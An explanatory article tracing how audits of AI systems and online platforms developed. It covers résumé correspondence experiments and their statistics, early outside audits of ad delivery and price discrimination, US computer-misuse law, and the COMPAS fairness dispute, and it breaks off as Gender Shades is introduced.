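# How audits of AI models, datasets and online platforms became an established practice

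## What an audit is, and the discrimination tests it grew from

An AI audit is an independent assessment of a particular AI system, dataset or online platform against stated expectations, meant to hold someone accountable for the result. The target may be software that ranks job applicants, a face-recognition service, a search engine or a social network's feed. Academics, journalists, civil-society groups, consultancies, law firms and regulators all carry out audits, and some laws now require them. The practice dates from about 2010, but its methods are older. Financial auditors had long worked as outside examiners bound to a standard. Social scientists had tested landlords and employers for racial discrimination by sending them pairs of applicants who differed in race but were otherwise as similar as possible.

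### The parts of an audit

The definition comes from *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024). Suppose an employer uses a program that ranks job applicants. The target of the audit is the version of the program that the employer runs, not hiring software in general, though a public model of the same kind can stand in if the maker keeps the product closed. The auditor then has to state an expectation, which can be as loose as a published principle of fairness or as exact as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The evidence is a measurement that compares what the program does with that expectation. Independence means that the people who built the program do not examine it, though a separate team in the same company may.

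*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) divides accountability into three powers: to demand information, to discuss it with the responsible party and to impose a sanction. An audit supplies information, but the power to impose a sanction usually lies with somebody else, such as a regulator, a court or a customer who can cancel the contract. Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits achieve the accountability they aim at.

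Other kinds of testing lack one or more of these parts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A benchmark for résumé ranking could show that one program beats another, but not whether either is good enough for this employer, or who must act if it is not. In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to make it fail. If hidden text in one résumé makes the program rank it wrongly, that shows that the failure is possible, but not how often it happens, and red teams often report only to the developer. Certification is a formal statement that a product meets a fixed list of requirements. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that member states designate as "notified bodies" check the documents and risk management of certain high-risk systems before sale. An auditor can use benchmark scores or red-team findings as evidence, and a certifier can rely on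 an audit. But an auditor can also choose an expectation that no certifier has adopted, and publish the result if the system fails.

### Who audits, and with what access

How much a reader can trust an audit depends partly on the auditor's relationship to the auditee, the organisation whose system is being examined. In an internal audit, the organisation examines its own system, as when a company's review team checks another team's training data and model before release. Verma, Padh and Thelisson note in *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) that companies rarely share the results and that outsiders give them little credence. In a contracted audit, the auditee hires an outside firm, as the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to do every year. In a third-party audit, the auditor is neither part of the auditee nor hired by it. The newsroom ProPublica did this kind of audit when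 it examined COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending.

Authors label auditors differently. Birhane and colleagues count every auditor with a contract as "internal", including firms that are "independent" under the Digital Services Act and "third-party" in many laws. The trade-off is much the same whatever the label. An auditor with a contract can get access to records and staff, but usually depends on the auditee for the job. An outsider is free to choose the target and the question, but has trouble getting data and may face retaliation from the company.

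Audits also differ in how much access the auditor has. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024) describes a 2023 study of this kind, in which Veldanda and colleagues altered résumés to disclose race, gender, political orientation or pregnancy, and asked the chatbots Claude, Bard and GPT whether each résumé suited a job category, yes or no. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the values it computes on a given input). Open-source software gives this access to anyone. One audit of Proctorio, a commercial program that watches students during exams, examined OpenCV, the open-source software it uses. An outside auditor may therefore have more access than a hired firm. Since 2023,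 researchers have been investigating how much access a sound audit needs.

### What accountants and social scientists contributed

A financial auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they follow accounting standards. The auditor did not prepare the accounts or write the standards, so the opinion is based on more than personal taste. It also comes with a stated degree of confidence, which accountants call assurance. A full annual audit gives "reasonable" assurance, which is high but not absolute. "Limited" assurance is lower and requires less work.

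A less obvious inheritance from accounting is the need for records that an examiner can use. The accounting scholar Michael Power, whom Verma and colleagues cite, described auditing as "an active process of making things auditable", meaning that an organisation has to keep such records before anyone can check it. AI developers often treat them as optional, which is one reason why rules modelled on those for financial auditors are hard to apply to AI.

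The other ancestor, the discrimination test, was based on the opposite assumption, that the party under test would hand over nothing. According to *AI Auditing* (Head and Metaxa, 2026), activists in the 1940s began visiting housing providers to see whether people of colour got equal treatment. After Britain and the United States outlawed housing discrimination in the 1960s, researchers sent out teams of white English, Black English and immigrant applicants to seek homes, jobs and services in person. In this method, called the paired test, two applicants match in everything that ought to matter except one trait, so a consistent difference in how they fare points to that trait.

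Matching people is hard, though. American researchers paired testers by height, weight, age, dialect and hairstyle and trained them for days, but critics still doubted that the two testers in a pair looked alike to an employer. The testers also knew the purpose of the study and could unintentionally behave in ways that produced the result they expected. Because each pair was expensive, studies used few of them, and one badly matched pair could change the findings. To avoid using testers, researchers can send applications on paper, which economists call a correspondence study.

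### The résumé experiment of 2001–2002

The best-known correspondence study is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They took real résumés from job-search websites, removed the names and swapped schools and employers between Boston and Chicago, so that no real job seeker was recognisable. They then sorted the altered résumés into higher and lower quality. From Massachusetts birth certificates for 1974 to 1979, they picked the names most distinctive of white or Black babies, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many people did not think of them as Black names, even though they were distinctively Black in the birth records.

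From July 2001 to May 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. They sent most employers four résumés, two higher-quality and two lower-quality, and randomly gave one in each pair a Black name and the other a white name. They then counted callbacks, meaning telephone messages or emails inviting the applicant to interview. The 2,435 résumés with white names had a callback rate of 9.65 per cent, compared with 6.45 per cent for the 2,435 with Black names.

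Two numbers summarise such a result. The gap is the difference between the groups' rates, 9.65 − 6.45 = 3.20 percentage points. The impact ratio is one group's rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, 6.45 ÷ 9.65 = 0.67, well under the four-fifths line. The same data also show that white names got 50 per cent more callbacks, because 9.65 ÷ 6.45 = 1.50. When few people in either group succeed, the difference looks small in percentage points and large as a ratio, so a careful audit gives both.

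Either number could be luck. The standard error measures how far the gap would typically stray from its true value if someone repeated the experiment with fresh employers. For two rates p₁ and p₂ from n₁ and n₂ résumés it is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

With the figures above this comes to 0.78 points. The observed gap is four times as large, which chance alone would almost never produce. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives the usual 95 per cent interval, here 1.7 to 4.7 points. (The formula treats each résumé as a separate draw, although several went to the same employer; Bertrand and Mullainathan checked that the finding survives when one allows for that.)

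The conclusions change quickly with fewer résumés. The first three rows below use the experiment's rates, and the last applies the same overall rates to a hypothetical small study.

| Sample | Résumés, white / Black names | Callback rates (%) | Gap (points) | Impact ratio | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All résumés | 2,435 / 2,435 | 9.65 / 6.45 | 3.20 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.7 to 4.7 |
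| Men's names | 575 / 549 | 8.87 / 5.83 | 3.04 | 0.66 | 1.55 | 0.0 to 6.1 |
| Women's names, sales jobs | 502 / 527 | 8.37 / 6.83 | 1.54 | 0.82 | 1.65 | −1.7 to 4.8 |
| Imagined small study | 200 / 200 | 9.65 / 6.45 | 3.20 | 0.67 | 2.72 | −2.1 to 8.5 |

For men's names the gap is almost as wide as in the whole sample, but the interval only just reaches zero. For women's names in sales, the impact ratio of 0.82 would pass the four-fifths rule, but the data fit a gap of 3.2 points about as well as they fit none. An auditor who had run only that part of the study would have had about as much reason to clear these employers as to condemn them. Halving the standard error takes four times as many résumés, and an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point gap takes about 1,100 in each group. Even in the full sample, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.55 to 0.81, so the experiment shows that a gap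 exists but doesn't quite establish that the true ratio is below four-fifths.

### What a paired test proves

Because the names were assigned at random, the study could show that they caused the difference in callbacks. Surveys of real workers cannot show this, since an employer always sees things about applicants that a researcher does not. But the study covered only callbacks for advertised jobs, so it did not measure differences in job offers or wages, or in access to jobs that people find through friends.

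A name on a résumé may suggest class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked for this and found little relation between a first name's callback rate and the education of the mothers who chose it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) raises a deeper form of this concern. Race is correlated with social background, which affects what a résumé contains, so two résumés that differ only in the name may describe a common kind of white applicant and a rare kind of Black applicant. The comparison still shows discrimination if those two people deserve equal treatment, but that is a moral premise the auditor has to argue for.

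The test also doesn't show the reason for the difference. An employer may dislike Black applicants (economists call this taste discrimination) or may guess at an individual's skills from beliefs about the group (statistical discrimination). *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (Neumark and Rich, 2019) points out that US law forbids both. An auditor checking for illegal treatment therefore often doesn't need to know the reason, but someone trying to fix the problem does.

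Varying more than the applicant's name can help explain why gaps arise. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (Braun, Bushnell and colleagues, 2026) reports on 36,880 applications from invented new graduates, sent in 2016 and 2017. Black men trailed white men by 5.1 points in management jobs and by 1.7 points in office support. Adding credentials such as a sales internship closed the gap between white men and other applicants in jobs where employers can screen against checkable criteria, but did not narrow it in jobs that depend on personal judgement. This suggests that room for judgement is part of the explanation, though the researchers could randomly assign credentials but not the nature of the job.

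### Heckman's criticism and the replies

The economist James Heckman made the most serious case against the method. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) reviewed in-person hiring tests from Chicago, Washington and Denver, starting with the raw counts. In Chicago and Denver, about 86 per cent of pairs were treated equally, meaning that both testers got the job or neither did, compared with 75 per cent in Washington. Heckman wrote that "only a zealot" could find pervasive discrimination in these results.

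The résumé experiment shows how much the result depends on which cases are counted. There, too, employers treated the races equally in 88 per cent of cases, but mostly because they called nobody. Among the 220 advertisements that drew any callback, 111 favoured white names, 46 Black names and 63 neither. Heckman's own table shows a similar advantage for white testers in Washington, where the white tester alone got the job 46 times and the Black tester alone 14 times. In Denver, Black testers did slightly better, but only 19 pairs had unequal outcomes.

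Heckman also objected that these tests sample the average employer. Applicants can avoid firms that discriminate, so the damage to their pay and prospects depends on the marginal firm, the one where the last of them has to take a job. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), showed that companies differ widely from the average. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies, with up to 125 jobs at each, and found a mean gap of 2.1 percentage points. The worst fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The study does not measure discrimination at the marginal firm, but that matters less to an auditor, who examines a named target. Its method could identify 23 companies as discriminating while limiting the expected share of false accusations to 5 per cent. It is unclear,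 as Kline and colleagues say, whether such statistics would win a lawsuit on their own, but a regulator could use them to decide whom to investigate.

The hardest objection is that even perfectly matched résumés can produce a racial gap when the employer has no bias. Suppose an employer invites an applicant if x + u reaches some threshold c, where x is the quality that the résumé shows and u is the quality that it does not. If u follows a bell curve that averages zero for both races but has a larger standard deviation σ for one of them, the chance of an invitation is Φ((x − c)/σ), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a point. With σ at 1.5 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants, résumés one unit below the threshold succeed 25.2 per cent of the time for white applicants and 15.9 per cent for Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.63. With résumés one unit above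 the threshold, the rates are 74.8 and 84.1 per cent, which looks like bias against whites, so the researcher's choice of résumé quality determines which race appears to face bias.

*Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) presented a way to test for this. The wider the spread of unseen quality in a group, the less its callbacks depend on the quality employers can see. If a study includes better and worse résumés, the analyst can compare how strongly résumé quality affects callbacks in each group, use this to estimate the ratio of the two spreads, and correct for it. The method assumes that employers value a given qualification equally in both groups and that unseen quality follows a bell curve.

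Bertrand and Mullainathan happened to have the data needed for this correction. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white applicants, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black applicants. This suggests a wider spread for Black applicants, the reverse of the example above. With the correction, the estimated penalty for a Black name grew from 3 percentage points to between 5 and 9. The estimates also became much less certain, with a standard error of about 4 points, and only one of the four main estimates is statistically significant at the conventional level. All four are significant once Neumark drops the résumé traits that fit the assumption worst.

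Neumark and Rich applied the correction to the ten studies with suitable data, from seven countries. The findings of discrimination in housing held up, but in the labour market just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. They note that the distortion would vanish if the invented applicants covered the same range of quality as the real ones. That is hard to arrange when testing human employers but easier with software, because an auditor can run the same program on thousands of altered résumés, strong and weak. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan used matched résumés to test screening tools built on language models. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), they found many of the race and gender disparities already known from older hiring algorithms.

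## The first audits of online platforms from outside, 2012–2016

A website can treat two visitors differently, and neither will know unless they compare screens. From about 2012, researchers adapted the paired test to detect this. They could not read the code behind an advertising network or an online shop, so they sent it searches or simulated visitors that differed in one respect and recorded the results. This cost far less than sending out human testers, because one computer could simulate hundreds of visitors. But websites change from minute to minute, which makes comparison harder. Some of the methods also may have been crimes under American law on computer misuse.

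### Advertisements beside names

A search for the name of the Harvard researcher Latanya Sweeney brought up an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?". The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records and had no arrest record under that name. *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013) tested whether such advertisements appeared more often beside names common among Black Americans. The study used 63 first names that, according to birth records, were given mainly to Black babies or mainly to white babies. About half of them came from Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment. Sweeney searched the web for real people with those first names and collected 2,184 full names. In September and October 2012, she searched for each full name on google.com and on reuters.com, where Google also supplied advertisements. She cleared the browser's stored data each time so that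 earlier searches could not affect later ones.

| Site | First names | Full names searched | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Black-identifying | 835 | 488 | 291 (60%) |
| Reuters | White-identifying | 1,349 | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| Google | Black-identifying | 835 | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| Google | White-identifying | 1,349 | 66 | 53 (80%) |

A gap as large as the one on Reuters would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The percentages cover only searches in which the company's advertisement appeared, and whether it appeared also depended on the name. Of all the names searched on Reuters, 35 per cent of the Black-identifying ones drew an arrest advertisement, compared with 23 per cent of the white-identifying ones. On Google, the company's advertisements hardly ever appeared beside white-identifying names. The pattern was clearest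 for names of people with professional degrees, where the figures on Reuters were 63 per cent for Black-identifying names and 47 per cent for white-identifying names. For names from social media and blogs, the figures were 57 and 51 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sweeney could not tell who was responsible. Instant Checkmate had given Google several versions of its text, and Google's system learned which version drew the most clicks and showed it more often. Instant Checkmate might have assigned the arrest versions to Black names, or readers might have clicked on them more often beside Black names, which would have led the system to show them there more often. In a December 2012 call, Instant Checkmate's representatives said that it had submitted the same text for groups of last names, regardless of first names. That would point to the readers' clicks, but an outsider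 could not check. In the acknowledgements, Sweeney thanked Harvard's lawyers for making publication possible "in the face of legal threats".

### Five designs for an outside audit

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) named this kind of work the algorithm audit and described five ways to do it. Its first example was SABRE, an American Airlines reservation system that listed many airlines' flights but favoured American's own. The company's president told Congress that it had built SABRE to gain this advantage. In 1984 the US regulator ordered operators of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

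That order made possible a **code audit**, in which a researcher obtains and examines the program's code. Reading the code often doesn't reveal what a platform's rules do, because the result also depends on the data. A program that discriminates by race, for example, is unlikely to contain a line telling it to do so. Even after Reddit published most of its ranking code, expert programmers disagreed about how part of it worked. A researcher who has permission to read the code runs little legal risk, but companies guard it as a trade secret, and publishing it can help spammers.

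In a **noninvasive user audit**, researchers ask people what a platform showed them, or collect their searches and results with their agreement. This method records real use and is unlikely to break the platform's terms of service. However, researchers cannot tell what caused a difference in results, because the people differ in many ways at once. People may also misremember what they saw or refuse to discuss their health or income. Software can solve the memory problem by recording what people see. In *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce*, Mikians, Gyarmati and colleagues (2013) used a browser extension to collect the prices that 340 people saw while shopping.

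A **scraping audit** sends a site many automated requests and saves the replies. A journalist at The Atlantic used one to count 76,897 film categories on Netflix. It works well for mapping what a site publishes, but the requests don't resemble how a person uses the site, and without random assignment the auditor again has trouble establishing causes. Sweeney's study is close to this design, though she varied the names, which made it more like an experiment. In 2014 the legal risk looked serious. A lawyer had told one member of Sandvig's team that scraping was almost certainly illegal under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking.

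The **sock puppet audit** most closely resembles a paired test. Programs pose as users who differ in one trait, and the researcher records what each sees. Because the researcher controls the trait, this design can show whether it causes different treatment, and it can cover subjects such as HIV status that real users may not want to discuss. It can't show how many real people get the same treatment. It carries the legal risk of scraping, and the platform can claim that the false accounts harmed it. Nobody knew how many fake users it would take to expose a fault, or whether that number would disturb the system under test.

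In a **crowdsourced audit**, hired people or volunteers replace the puppets, for example by running the same search from many countries. This yields the same kind of data but costs more, and participants who pretend to be someone else still give the platform false information. Sandvig and colleagues still considered this the most promising design, because the hacking law seemed unlikely to apply to a person using a website by hand. They found it absurd that a researcher could apparently hire a person to act like a program but not use a program to act like a person.

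The five designs have lasted. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later gave regulators a list of six methods that differs from the original five mainly by adding audits through an API, the interface a platform offers to other software.

### Control accounts and the price of a hotel room

In 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that the office-supplies chain Staples charged different prices in different places and that the travel site Orbitz showed more expensive hotels to Mac users, according to The Conversation's *Buyer beware*. Staples's practice is called price discrimination, charging different prices for the same item, and Orbitz's is called price steering, ordering results so that some shoppers see more expensive items first.

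An auditor can easily mistake ordinary variation for price discrimination or steering. A room may sell out between two searches, or two of the site's data centres may hold different stock lists. The site may also be running an A/B test, in which it randomly shows visitors different versions of a page. In 2014 Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*, accounted for this noise by adding a control account, a second copy of one of the accounts under test. For example, to test whether a shop charges Safari users more than Firefox users, an auditor sends three identical searches at once, one from Safari and two from Firefox. If the two Firefox searches disagree on 4 per cent of prices, and Safari and Firefox disagree on 9 per cent, then noise accounts for about 4 points of the 9 and the browser for about 5. The auditor can estimate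 how many more prices differed than noise would explain, but can't tell which ones differed because of the browser. Even that estimate takes many searches over several days.

A control account can measure noise only if its conditions match those of the other accounts. Hannak and colleagues therefore ran every version of a search at the same time and sent all the traffic from neighbouring internet addresses in Boston to fixed servers. This ruled out timing and location as explanations for differences between accounts, but it also meant that the study could not detect prices that varied by location, which Mikians's group had already found.

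The study began with 300 real people because a control account is as artificial as the fake users it is compared with, and so cannot correct for fake users who behave unlike people. The participants were recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Whenever a participant's browser ran a search, a server repeated it twice at the same time from browsers with no history, which served as controls. The study covered 16 shops and travel sites and found some personalisation on nine. Most sites showed the participants different prices for under 0.5 per cent of products, but the differences could reach hundreds of dollars. One participant saw a hotel price of $633 where both controls saw $565.

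Real users differ in too many ways for the team to tell what triggered a price, so they then changed one feature at a time on fake accounts. For a week they booked cheap hotel rooms on some accounts and expensive ones on others, then cancelled the bookings at the end of the experiment. Cheaptickets and Orbitz charged logged-in members less for about 5 per cent of hotels, by $12 on average. Travelocity charged iPhone and iPad users about $15 less for a similar share of hotels. Home Depot, a hardware chain, charged Android users more for about 6 per cent of products, but only by 41 cents on average.

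On Expedia, the control account's results never matched those of its twin, but they did match those of other accounts that had nothing obvious in common with it. The researchers guessed that the site was randomly sorting visitors into groups according to their cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a browser. They checked this with a browser that deleted its cookies after every search, and it moved from group to group as they expected. Two of the three groups saw more expensive hotels at the top of the page. Without the control, an auditor could easily have blamed the difference on the browser or operating system. Expedia confirmed that it ran A/B tests but denied price discrimination on rental cars, for which real users had seen different prices. The fake accounts never reproduced those differences, so their cause remained unknown.

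These results cover the spring of 2014. Researchers at the same university later tested a browser tool for shoppers and found little price discrimination but much more steering, according to Northeastern University's *New web tool helps online shoppers detect price discrimination on e-commerce sites*.

### AdFisher and the permutation test

Hannak's group had to decide in advance which features and prices to compare. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) introduced AdFisher, a tool that automatically looks for differences and calculates whether chance could explain them. In its best-known experiment, in May 2014, the tool opened 1,000 fresh browsers. It set the gender on Google's Ad Settings page to male for a random half of them and to female for the rest. Each browser then visited 100 employment websites and collected the advertisements Google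 showed on the Times of India's site.

Random assignment means that only the gender setting differs systematically between the groups. Small differences remain, such as which browser loads a page first, but they are as likely to favour one group as the other. The researchers could run only ten browsers at once, and advertisements change over the day, so they worked in 100 blocks of ten. They assigned the gender setting at random within each block and compared browsers only with others in the same block.

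The permutation test then asks how often the drawing of lots alone would have produced such a large difference. Imagine one block in which all five "male" browsers see a certain advertisement and none of the five "female" ones do. There are 252 ways to divide ten browsers into two groups of five. If the gender setting had no effect, each browser would have seen the same advertisements under any label, so the auditor can keep the observations fixed and go through all 252 ways of assigning the labels. Only one gives such a complete split in favour of men. The p-value is the share of assignments that do at least as well as the real one:

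p = (assignments with a difference at least as large as the observed one) / (all assignments) = 1/252 ≈ 0.004.

If four "male" browsers and one "female" browser had seen the advertisement, 26 of the 252 assignments would have produced a difference at least as large, and p would be 0.10, too high to rule out chance. This is why the experiment needed many blocks. The test does not assume that the browsers are independent, which matters because they all draw on the same advertisers' budgets.

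The auditor still has to choose what to count. Searching thousands of advertisements for the one with the widest gap would always turn something up. AdFisher avoids this by training a simple model on 900 of the browsers to predict a browser's gender setting from its advertisements, then testing the model on the other 100. The model was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The ten blocks in the test group allow about 10²⁴ assignments, so the tool tried a million at random. None did as well as the actual assignment, and the reported p-value of 0.0000053 is a cautious upper limit consistent with that count of zero.

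The advertisements that best predicted whether a browser was in the male group were for a coaching service for executive jobs paying "$200k+". In May, Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. This experiment was the only one of five on gender to give a significant result. When the researchers repeated it in July, the coaching advertisements appeared only 48 times, always to the male group, which was too few to establish a difference. The May result is therefore strong evidence about one advertiser's campaign in that month, but only weak evidence about how Google's advertising treated women in general.

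A less famous result was more consistent. Browsers that had visited websites about substance abuse saw 3,309 advertisements for a rehabilitation centre, while the control group saw none. The Ad Settings page, which Google offered to show users what it had inferred about them, stayed blank. Three variations of the experiment also gave significant results.

AdFisher shares the main weakness of sock puppets. Its browsers started with no history and all ran on one machine, and changing a gender setting does not reproduce a woman's browsing history. Datta and colleagues did not claim that ordinary users saw the same advertisements. Like Sweeney, they could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or some interaction between them was responsible. They estimated that their 21 experiments cost advertisers about $400 in total.

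### The legal barrier

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Most large platforms forbid automated collection and false accounts in their terms of service, and prosecutors had sometimes treated breaking those terms as unauthorised access. Sandvig and colleagues pointed to Andrew Auernheimer, who was sentenced to three and a half years for collecting data from a public AT&T website. An appeals court overturned the conviction in April 2014, but only because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so the decision gave researchers no protection.

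In 2016 four researchers and a news publisher sued the US government. The researchers were Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios, who co-wrote *Auditing Algorithms*, and Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, who co-wrote the price study. They argued that the act violated their freedom of speech by making it a crime to test websites for discrimination. Mislove and Wilson planned to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring sites. In March 2020, in Sandvig v. Barr, a federal district court in Washington held that breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the act. The planned research was therefore lawful under the act, so the judge dismissed the case without deciding the free-speech question. The ruling did not bind other courts.

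The Supreme Court ruled on the scope of the act in Van Buren v. United States in June 2021. A Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The justices held, by six votes to three, that people exceed their authorised access when they enter files or databases that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they are entitled to see. In a footnote, the majority left open whether a written policy can put something off limits or whether that takes a technical barrier, such as a password. Whether a sock puppet audit breaks the act depends on the answer, because the site's software lets the false account in and only the terms forbid it.

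Two developments in 2022 reduced auditors' risk of prosecution but left them open to lawsuits. The Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges merely for breaking a site's terms of service, such as by creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites, though a later administration can withdraw this policy. In hiQ v. LinkedIn, a federal appeals court held that scraping public web pages probably does not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Later that year, however, a lower court found that hiQ, a data company, had breached its contract with LinkedIn, partly because people it hired had created fake profiles. Crowdsourced audits are therefore legally riskier than they seemed in 2014 if participants use false identities.

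Neither Congress nor the Supreme Court appears to have closed these gaps since. In 2026, a US researcher who reads public pages has little reason to fear federal prosecution, while one who opens false accounts has somewhat more reason to. Either may still face a breach-of-contract suit, a charge under a state computer-crime law or a ban from the platform.

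## Audits of commercial AI models and risk scores, 2016–2019

From 2016, auditors also examined models that companies sell to courts, police forces, hospitals and software developers. A risk score goes to a judge or a doctor, and the person it describes may never see it, so auditors had to obtain records of past scores or pose as customers. Unlike the résumé experiments, these audits could often compare predictions with what later happened. These comparisons led to a dispute over which errors a fair model should make equally often for each group.

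### ProPublica and the COMPAS score

COMPAS, sold by the American company Northpointe (now Equivant), rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly when deciding whether to release people before trial, and the state's strong open-records laws allowed ProPublica to request the scores. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published with ProPublica's May 2016 article, describes how reporters obtained scores for 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 and kept the 11,757 who were scored before trial. They then matched names and birth dates to court records to see who was arrested for a new offence within two years. According to Northpointe's manual, supervising agencies took more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones, so the reporters counted medium and high scores, meaning 5 or more, as "higher risk".

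ProPublica compared how often the risk ratings were wrong for each group, among the 7,214 people it believed it could follow for two years. This differs from an impact ratio, which would have compared how often each group got a higher-risk rating.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low rating | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk rating | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low rating | 532 | 461 |
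| New arrest, higher-risk rating | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk ratings followed by a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the score had rated higher risk. For Black defendants, this was 805 out of 1,795. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the score had rated low risk. Black defendants had a higher false positive rate, while white defendants had a higher false negative rate.

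Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the charge of racial bias. The company pointed to the last row of the table, which shows that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for both races, a property called predictive parity. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, three criminal-justice researchers, reanalysed the data and also found no predictive bias. They tested for calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the same chance of a new arrest whatever their race. ProPublica accepted that the ratings were right about 60 per cent of the time for both groups, but held that the unequal errors were still a racial disparity.

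### Why both sides could be right

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 defendants, and police later rearrest 500 people in group A and 250 in group B. A risk score flags 60 per cent of the future arrestees in each group, and 60 per cent of its flags in each group are correct. In group A, it flags 300 people who are later rearrested and 200 of the 500 who are not, a false positive rate of 40 per cent. In group B, it flags 150 people who are later rearrested and 100 of the 750 who are not, a false positive rate of 13 per cent. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but people who are not rearrested are three times as likely to be flagged if they are in group A.

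Adjusting the score can't remove the conflict. The score would have to flag 300 harmless people in group B to give that group a false positive rate of 40 per cent too. To keep 60 per cent of its flags correct, it would also have to flag 450 future arrestees, but group B has only 250.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gave the general rule. If p is the share of a group with a new arrest (the base rate), PPV the share of flags that are right, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate, then

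FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If a risk score has the same positive predictive value for two groups with different rearrest rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be the same for the two groups. In ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were rearrested. If Black defendants had the white rearrest rate but the same positive predictive value and false negative rate as before, their false positive rate would be 27 per cent instead of 45. Most of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found therefore follows from the difference in rearrest rates.

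Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result without relying on a cut-off. They required calibration in each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and likewise for non-reoffenders. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, and coming close to all three requires coming close to one of those cases. The result applies to estimates made by human judges as well as by software.

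An auditor has to choose a measure and defend the choice. Chouldechova tied the choice to how people use the score. If a high rating brings a harsher penalty, unequal false positive rates mean that people who would not reoffend are more likely to receive that penalty in one group than in the other. If a high rating brings extra support, the same inequality may benefit the group with the higher rate. Broward County used COMPAS in decisions about pretrial release, which favours ProPublica's measure. But equalising the error rates would generally require a court to treat two people with the same estimated risk differently because of their race. The base rates are also questionable because they count arrests, not crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still overstate how often Black defendants offend.

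ProPublica also made an argument that the theorems do not address. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, it stressed that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher-risk rating than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later record of arrest. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because COMPAS draws on more than 130 questions, most of which the comparison left out, and Black defendants were rearrested more often than white defendants in every risk category.

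The audit also contained a mistake that went unnoticed for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the dates on which defendants got their scores. ProPublica had rightly dropped people scored after 1 April 2014 who had no new arrest, because their two-year follow-up was not yet over, but it had kept the 998 who had been rearrested. This raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. After the correction, only 55 per cent of higher-risk ratings for Black defendants and 49 per cent for white defendants were right, fewer than either ProPublica or Northpointe had thought. Low ratings were right more often than before, at 73 and 78 per cent, and overall accuracy hardly changed. ProPublica's central finding still held, because the false negative rates barely moved and the false positive rates, which depend only on people with no new arrest,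 stayed the same. Northpointe had used the same files in its defence and missed the error too. Barenstein could find it because ProPublica had published its data.

### Gender Shades

The next well-known audit measured errors that nobody could defend as a trade-off. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial services that classify faces as male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) sold these services to developers through an API, so the auditors could send pictures as a developer would, without fake browsing histories.

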